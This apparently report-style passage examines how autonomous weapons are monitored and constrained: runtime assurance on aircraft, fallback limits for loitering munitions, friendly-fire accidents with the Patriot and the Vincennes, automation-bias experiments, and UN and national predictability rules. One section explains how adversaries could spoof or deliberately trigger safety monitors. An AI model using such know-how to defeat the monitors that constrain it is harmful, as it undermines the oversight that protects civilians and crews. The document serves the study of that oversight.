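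The standards organisation ASTM International adopted this design in F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The standard covers aircraft with several backup controllers, such as one that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. These controllers can conflict when, for example, an aircraft is heading for both a hillside and the edge of forbidden airspace, and may be able to miss the hill only by crossing that edge. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if it breaks the other limit.

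### How far from the boundary the monitor must act

Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 40 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres a second squared, but cannot turn. It needs

40² / (2 × 8) = 100 metres

to stop. If half a second passes between the monitor's reading and the moment the brakes take hold, the drone covers another 20 metres, so the monitor must act 120 metres from the boundary. A drone travelling at this speed 110 metres from the boundary has broken no limit, but it is already outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. At 24 metres a second it would need only 48 metres.

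These figures assume perfect measurements. To be safe, the monitor has to allow for the worst error it might face:

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must act |
|---|---|
| No errors | 120 m |
| Position wrong by up to 10 m | 130 m |
| The same, and speed up to 2 m/s higher than measured | 141 m |
| The same, and braking of only 6 m/s² | 178 m |

A larger margin leaves less room for the mission. In a square search area 1 kilometre wide, a margin of 120 metres lets the drone fly at full speed in any direction across 58% of the square. A margin of 178 metres reduces this to 41%. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation and the position error then grows by 1 metre a second, the margin reaches the centre of the square in less than five and a half minutes, and the drone can no longer safely fly at full speed anywhere in the square.

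Real limits involve more than one distance and one speed. The Department of Defense calls it a "significant challenge" to work out a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. A monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state at each check, instead of calculating the whole safe set in advance. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often more practical for complicated machines, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors as the manoeuvre gets longer.

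### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. Here the complex controller is a human pilot, who may black out or become disoriented. The monitor predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

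In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots Auto GCAS has saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Aviation Week reports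 that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jet types.

The designers worried at least as much about unnecessary recoveries. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 310 metres in that time.

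One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Counts of false recoveries in service are much harder to find than counts of saves. The saves are strong evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it, but they do not show how often it interferes unnecessarily.

Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy task, because the ground stays still, its height is mapped, and pulling up is nearly always safe.

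### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and carry experimental software. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the aircraft protects its crew. The aircraft confines the experimental software to part of the F-16's normal range of flight, which leaves room to recover. If the software crosses any of a set of limits called safety trips, the aircraft switches it off and returns to ordinary F-16 controls. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time.

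The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The learned controllers flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let teams update a controller and fly it again within hours. DARPA's programme manager told Breaking Defense that early flights had shown "some differences" from simulation, which made testing in real aircraft worthwhile.

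This is good evidence that limits and safety pilots allow rapid testing of software nobody fully understands, but much weaker evidence that the software is reliable. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights and used identical software, the lack of interventions would rule out only an intervention rate above 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Kohler also gives no figure for how often the automatic trips operated.

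In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a gentler kind of limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the two controllers instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. A human pilot, rather than a learned controller, tried to break limits on height, g-force and position in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and on the right side of its boundary, but it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the controls respond. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the minimum height, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing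 Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier applied similar limits to a neural network, but only in simulation.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A's tests lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the aircraft used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. That met the objection about sensors, but a training jet over a test range is a much easier target than an enemy who jams and deceives. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that testers also tried new rules to stop autonomous software exceeding limits set by its users, but gives no results. DARPA's next programme flies other modified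 F-16s, still with people supervising the software, according to D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

### Limits without predictions

Runtime assurance limits a machine's actions without predicting them. The crew of the X-62A do not need to know which turn the software will choose, as long as the aircraft can recover from it. A similar monitor could make a commander confident that a loitering munition will stay in its search area, but it would not help the commander predict which vehicle the munition will hit there.

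Most work on the method has concerned the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). That study extends it to higher-level commands, for example by checking whether a car's next task would take it into a restricted area. Applying the method to a weapon requires a measurement that shows when a limit is near and a fallback that is safe to use:

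| Limit on a loitering munition | What the monitor needs to measure | Fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the search area | Position | Turn back | Jamming and false signals |
| Stop after 20 minutes | Time | Disarm and crash in an empty field | The field may not be empty |
| Attack only certain radars | Radio signal | Do not attack | The enemy can imitate the signal |
| Attack only armoured vehicles | Type of vehicle | Do not attack | The monitor needs a recogniser of its own |
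| Never attack anyone who is surrendering | No agreed measurement | Do not attack | The monitor cannot tell when to act |

### Safe fallbacks in battle

A driverless car can often pull over safely, but a drone that circles or hovers under fire is easier to shoot down. The 30 Navy boats that idled during an exercise only had to wait for a tow, but in a battle they would have been stationary targets.

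A ship's defensive gun is a harder case because the monitor may have no safe action to switch to. If an approaching object might be either a friendly aircraft or a missile, firing could kill the aircraft's crew and holding fire could kill the ship's.

Even a good fallback may be available only for part of a mission. If a munition diving at 100 kilometres an hour needs 40 metres to pull up, no monitor can stop the attack in the last 1.4 seconds, even if a bus arrives beside the tank.

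An enemy who knows the rules may also trigger the fallback on purpose. False satellite signals could make a munition calculate that it has left its search area and abandon the attack. Worse, they could make a munition outside the area calculate that it is well inside. If an uncrewed fighter always turns away from a predicted collision, its opponent has an incentive to fly straight at it.

Comparing positions from satellite navigation with other sources, such as a map of roads and rivers, makes deception harder. Engineers can also let crews reduce the margins when the mission justifies it. Auto GCAS has a setting with smaller margins for low flying, but it gives less protection.

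Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor gives attackers more hardware and software to exploit, while the Department of Defense counts it as a defence against corrupted code. Both can be right, because an attacker who corrupts the complex controller still has to get past the monitor, but corrupting the monitor alone may be enough to stop the mission.

### Why target selection resists the method

A munition usually has an easy fallback when its choice of target is doubtful, which is not to attack, but it is hard to know when to use it. If engineers had a simple program that could reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones, they would use it instead of the neural network.

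A second recogniser can still help. On the road where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, only 49% of the munition's alarms were right. Suppose a recogniser with a thermal camera must confirm each alarm before the munition attacks, and it confirms 95% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones. For every 1,000 vehicles, about 9 correct alarms and 1 false alarm remain, so 90% are right. But if both recognisers learned from vehicles on the same training ground, they may make the same mistakes. If the second one confirms 80% of the false alarms, only 53% of the remaining alarms are right. The second recogniser also needs as much testing as the first, so it is not the simple, trusted program that runtime assurance normally relies on.

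### Limits on area, time and target type

Limits on area and time can reduce mistakes without making the recogniser any better. Suppose 300 civilian vehicles an hour pass through a search area, and the munition wrongly flags 1% of them, independently of one another. In two hours it scans 600, so if no military target appears first, it has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle. If the commander cuts the time to 20 minutes and the area to a third, the munition scans about 33 civilian vehicles and the chance falls to 28%. The munition also becomes less likely to find a tank, unless reconnaissance has shown where to look.

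A limit on the number of attacks can contain a failure that nobody predicted. In the example where 20 launchers made 80 mistaken attacks before their operators could stop them, requiring approval after each launcher's first shot would have reduced the total to 20.

Limits on target type are most dependable when they use a simple physical measurement. If a separate program blocks a ship's gun from firing at anything slower than 300 metres a second, the gun cannot attack a person, a car or an airliner at normal cruising speed, provided that its radar measures speed correctly. The limit also weakens the ship's defence, because the gun cannot stop a slower cruise missile. A limit such as "armoured vehicles only" is less dependable, because enforcing it depends on software that recognises the type of target.

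Some legal proposals for autonomous weapons include limits of these kinds. The limits are worthwhile as technical measures even though they leave the individual choice of target unpredictable. A munition that stays within them will not attack a town 50 kilometres away or search for targets the next morning. But a 28% chance of flagging a civilian vehicle is still high, and a monitor that checks only position and time will not prevent an attack on one.

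## Can human operators foresee and correct what a system will do?

Armed forces often rely on a person to stop a weapon that is about to attack the wrong target. This works only if the person has an accurate idea of what the system will do next, knows what is happening around it, has the authority to intervene, and has time to do so. Suppose each of these conditions holds in 90% of emergencies. If they are independent, all four hold in

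0.9^4 = 0.656,

or about 66%, so the supervisor can prevent at most two-thirds of the mistaken attacks. If the conditions always fail together, the figure is 90%. People have supervised highly automated air-defence weapons for decades, and the accidents show how each condition can fail.

### The Tornado, March 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system in which a computer classifies the objects a radar detects. According to MIT Technology Review, these classifications appear as icons on a screen at the control station. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

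On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's screen meant that such a missile was coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

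The crew had the authority to fire and followed their rules of engagement. But their information was poor, for several reasons:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
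- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the people beside it.

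### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley is an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems. In his account, two settings together determined what the system would do:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
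|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

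Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Commanders had introduced the standby step to give people more control, but it also created a new way to launch by accident. The officer could have foreseen this launch without understanding how the computer classified missiles. A warning on the screen that any launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have been enough.

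Accounts of the original error differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet, which happened to be nearby. He also argues that the crews did what the army had trained them to do.

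### Why the crews trusted the computer

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the task force identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

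Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American batteries carried out only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of their targets were friendly. The share is this high because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy targets, the same effect that makes most alarms false on a road with few military vehicles. An operator who approved every launch would have been right nine times out of eleven. To do better, the operator would have had to pick out the two mistakes, in about a minute each.

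Such mistakes were also too rare for crews to learn from experience. Up to 40 American batteries were in the field for 30 days, and they made about one mistaken shootdown for every 600 days that a battery operated. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the army's study of the human causes, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the army that Patriot could misclassify what it detected, but that this knowledge did not reach operator training. The army's own inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

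The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports better supervision but doubts that people can provide it reliably, because they are very poor at watching for rare events and taking over at short notice. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

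Requiring more people to approve a launch can also use up the time available. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for this to be practical. The rule was not tested during the campaign because there were no more missiles to shoot at. He accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary when many missiles attack at once.

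### The Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years before the Patriot crews trusted computers that were wrong, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made a fatal mistake although their computer was right. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

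The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew believed:

| | Recorded by Aegis at launch | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, matching an F-14 fighter |

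The false identification probably began with a setting on the device that queried aircraft transponders. A sailor selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the device remained set to receive replies from the area around the airfield, and it probably picked up one from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and several crew members began to interpret later information to fit that identification, which Navy medical specialists called "scenario fulfillment". One officer did jump up and say the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

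The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. Reports that the aircraft was descending began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, but individual consoles could, including one directly in front of his air-defence adviser, who did not check the altitude. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. They recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens.

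Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably didn't settle the decision by itself. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

The ship's data were accurate but less helpful than the table suggests, because the computer used the same label for two aircraft at different times. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), explains that the computer first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its label to 4131 to match another ship's. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The investigation's timeline is consistent with this. It records that a console operator briefly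 selected 4474 and that the system showed an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots.

Meanwhile, the captain of the frigate Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals. He assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he did not tell its captain, who decided to fire.

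Teaching crews to distrust computers might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. In both cases the crew needed a quick way to check a claim, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. The problem persists. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss and a near miss with a second aircraft to many problems, some systemic.

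### Experiments on reliance

Accidents show that people can rely too much on automation, but not how common this is. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. For a Patriot crew, this would be a screen that recommends firing instead of only showing "descending fast, no reply to query".

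A person and an AI system may also perform worse together than one of them would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was more accurate than the person, and to improve it when the person was more accurate. An armed force therefore cannot assume that an operator's approval makes an accurate recognition system safer, and has to test the operator and system together.

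Reliance also depends on what people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results may not apply to trained crews. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design can contribute to overreliance even among highly trained users such as pilots.

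### What explanations add

An explanation might give operators the quick check they need. For example, a target recogniser could highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced its answer, so that an operator could see whether it had responded to a gun barrel or a shadow. DARPA ran a research programme on such methods from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but they improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

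Another experiment suggests that explanations can also hide an AI system's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Some invented figures show why a test could miss this. Suppose a recogniser is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator chooses between "military" and "civilian" after seeing its answer:

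| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the operator accepts | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers the operator accepts | 70% | 85% |
| Correct final decisions per 100 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Recogniser's mistakes that the operator corrects | 3 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 |

The explanation improves overall accuracy because the operator rejects fewer correct answers, but the operator also catches only half as many of the recogniser's mistakes. If the operator is there to prevent mistaken attacks, testers need to report the last row separately.

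People who can foresee what a system will do may still fail to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

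The results may be mixed partly because some explanations take more effort to check than others. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. An operator can quickly check whether a highlighted shape is a gun barrel, but not whether a network has weighted 200 features of a picture correctly.

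An explanation that is easy to read may still be uninformative. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. For a picture of a dog, a neural network produced one map of the parts that supported the label "Siberian husky" and another of the parts that supported "transverse flute". The two maps looked almost the same, so an operator could not have told from the map alone whether the label was sensible or absurd.

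### How much explanation operators need

The philosopher Nathan Wood concludes that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair military systems. Weapons that run on simple rules need no special method to explain them. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explanations as a substitute for training people on the particular system they use.

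He compares a good operator to the handler of a military dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but has worked with it long enough to know when it will behave normally and when it may not. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what this one will do. He wants armed forces to build similar familiarity by training people and AI systems together.

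Wood's article partly responds to earlier work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, describes the common view that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. He adds that even a very reliable drone, sent to map unknown tunnels, will act in ways its operators cannot predict exactly. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He is concerned instead with whether operators can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle.

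That is a useful test, and the F/A-18 case supports it. The battalion officer needed to know what would happen when the launchers became ready, not why the computer had reported a missile. But the comparison with dogs has limits. Unlike a dog, a system can change overnight, because a software update can alter how every copy behaves. A loitering munition flies only once, so its operator can become familiar with the model but not with the individual weapon. Familiarity can also make operators complacent, and Hawley warns that long periods of success discourage people from checking.

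Familiarity with a system is also least useful in situations that are new to both the operator and the system. In those situations, an understandable explanation of the system's behaviour could help if the operator had time to check it. For example, a supervisor who sees that a vehicle has stopped because of a red tarpaulin can guess that it will stop at the next one too. A reasonable approach is to train operators to predict a system's behaviour, measure how accurately they predict it, and keep only the explanations that help them catch its mistakes.

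### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, has increased concern about how much time people have to check targets that AI helps to find. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over these targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They warned about the pace of targeting but did not measure how long reviewers spent on each target.

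The arithmetic shows why that measurement matters. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and ten officers review them in eight-hour shifts. Each target gets

10 × 8 × 60 / 1,000 = 4.8 minutes.

If the software proposes 3,000, each gets 96 seconds. That might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher, but not to find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last checked it. Review time alone is a poor measure of supervision. An officer who rejects nothing may be reviewing excellent proposals or approving them without thought. To tell the difference, testers could insert known errors into exercises and count how many the officers catch. Richard and colleagues add that, without a stable baseline for how well a language-model agent performs, nobody can judge whether its operators trust it too much.

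The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is also part of the debate about AI targeting. The testimony to Congress does not establish that AI selected the school or that a reviewer missed an AI system's mistake. To establish either, an inquiry would have to find out where the target came from, when someone last checked the information about it, and what the people who approved the strike saw.

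## How predictable must a weapon be, and how is that judged?

If an operator has only seconds or minutes to check a target, much of the judgement about an autonomous weapon has to be made earlier, when a government decides whether to field it and a commander decides whether to launch it. International law requires both to consider what the weapon is likely to do, but sets no minimum success rate. Governments spent three years at the United Nations discussing how to word a requirement for predictability, and still disagree about whether any such rule should be binding.

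### What the law asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine, when studying, developing or buying a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not explain how to carry out this legal review, and states need not publish the results. The United States never joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. It discloses the procedure but not its findings on particular weapons, according to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023).

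The reviewers have to consider the rules that will apply when someone uses the weapon. Three of them depend on a forecast:

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. An attack is indiscriminate if nobody can direct the weapon at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires.
- Proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.
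- Precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Proportionality is hard to judge without a good forecast of the weapon's behaviour, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the loitering munition searches a road where the only civilian vehicle is a bus carrying 20 people, and a hit would kill them all. If the munition picks the wrong vehicle on 1 mission in 100, as in its desert trials, the expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 deaths. At 40 missions in 100, as in its village trials, the expected loss is 8 deaths. Lawyers don't reduce proportionality to a sum like this, but a commander who can't tell which figure is closer has little basis for weighing the lives at risk against the value of destroying a tank.

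### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects" (ICRC, 2022). In a newer position paper, it describes these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain (ICRC, 2026). The word "sufficiently" is essential because the ICRC regards all autonomous weapons as unpredictable to some extent, so a ban on all unpredictability would cover every one of them.

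For the weapons that remain legal, it calls for limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It would also confine them to places without civilians and require that people can intervene and switch them off.

Even a weapon that recognised objects perfectly could strike a civilian one, because an object's status can change while its appearance stays the same. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore proposes that autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status is much less likely to change between launch and impact.

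The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and driverless cars already set strict requirements for predictability and reliability (ICRC, 2019). That is a fair reason to expect as much of weapons, although autopilot makers don't have to plan for an enemy who alters the surroundings to deceive the system.

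### American and British standards

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves officials to decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon. It does not ban unpredictable weapons as a category, but tests must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Lawyers review each weapon before development and again before fielding.

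American safety engineers also use MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 military standard. For hardware, they rate the risk of a possible accident by combining its severity with its probability. According to the standard, the probability of a software failure is hard to determine, so for software they rate how much control it has over the hazard. Software that can cause an accident before anyone could intervene goes into the highest category and needs the most thorough analysis and testing. This directs effort sensibly, but a team could do all the required work and still not know how often its munition will choose the wrong vehicle.

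Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). The rules implement five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The ministry must keep checking this as systems learn or move to new settings. British military safety rules also require a safety case, defined as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Neither country sets one numerical threshold for all weapons, which is reasonable because an error rate that is tolerable in an empty desert may be too high in a town.

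### The wording of the UN text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the group's working definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what it was designed to do. A weapon falls outside the definition if it attacks only a specific group of targets that people have chosen themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If people give the weapon a category, such as "armoured vehicles", and it selects which ones to attack, it counts as autonomous.

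The July 2026 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. According to the ICRC, it also called for weapons to be "adequately predictable and reliable" and to be tested in realistic and variable environments.

A later draft left out that adverb because some delegates found it ambiguous, and added that a weapon's effects had to be predictable as well as its operation. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Singapore noted that several delegations were still asking what standard of predictability the clause required, and wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" put back. Britain also preferred "sufficiently". Australia proposed as a practical test that a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement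 and to keep its effects lawful. Ukraine called the clause "ordinary common sense" and said any responsible user would want a predictable weapon.

Australia's test seems the most useful of these because it requires only the forecasts needed to comply with the law. A commander who sends the munition against a column of ten tanks in an evacuated area doesn't need to know which tank it will hit. If the tanks are on a road that buses also use, the commander needs a much better idea of which vehicle it will hit.

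States also disagreed about whether tests should include simulations. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted "realistic" ones, while Britain wanted them only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. Another disagreement was about which modifications should lead to a new legal review. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, required one after changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material", a term more familiar to weapons lawyers. Neither word sets a threshold, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't set one either.

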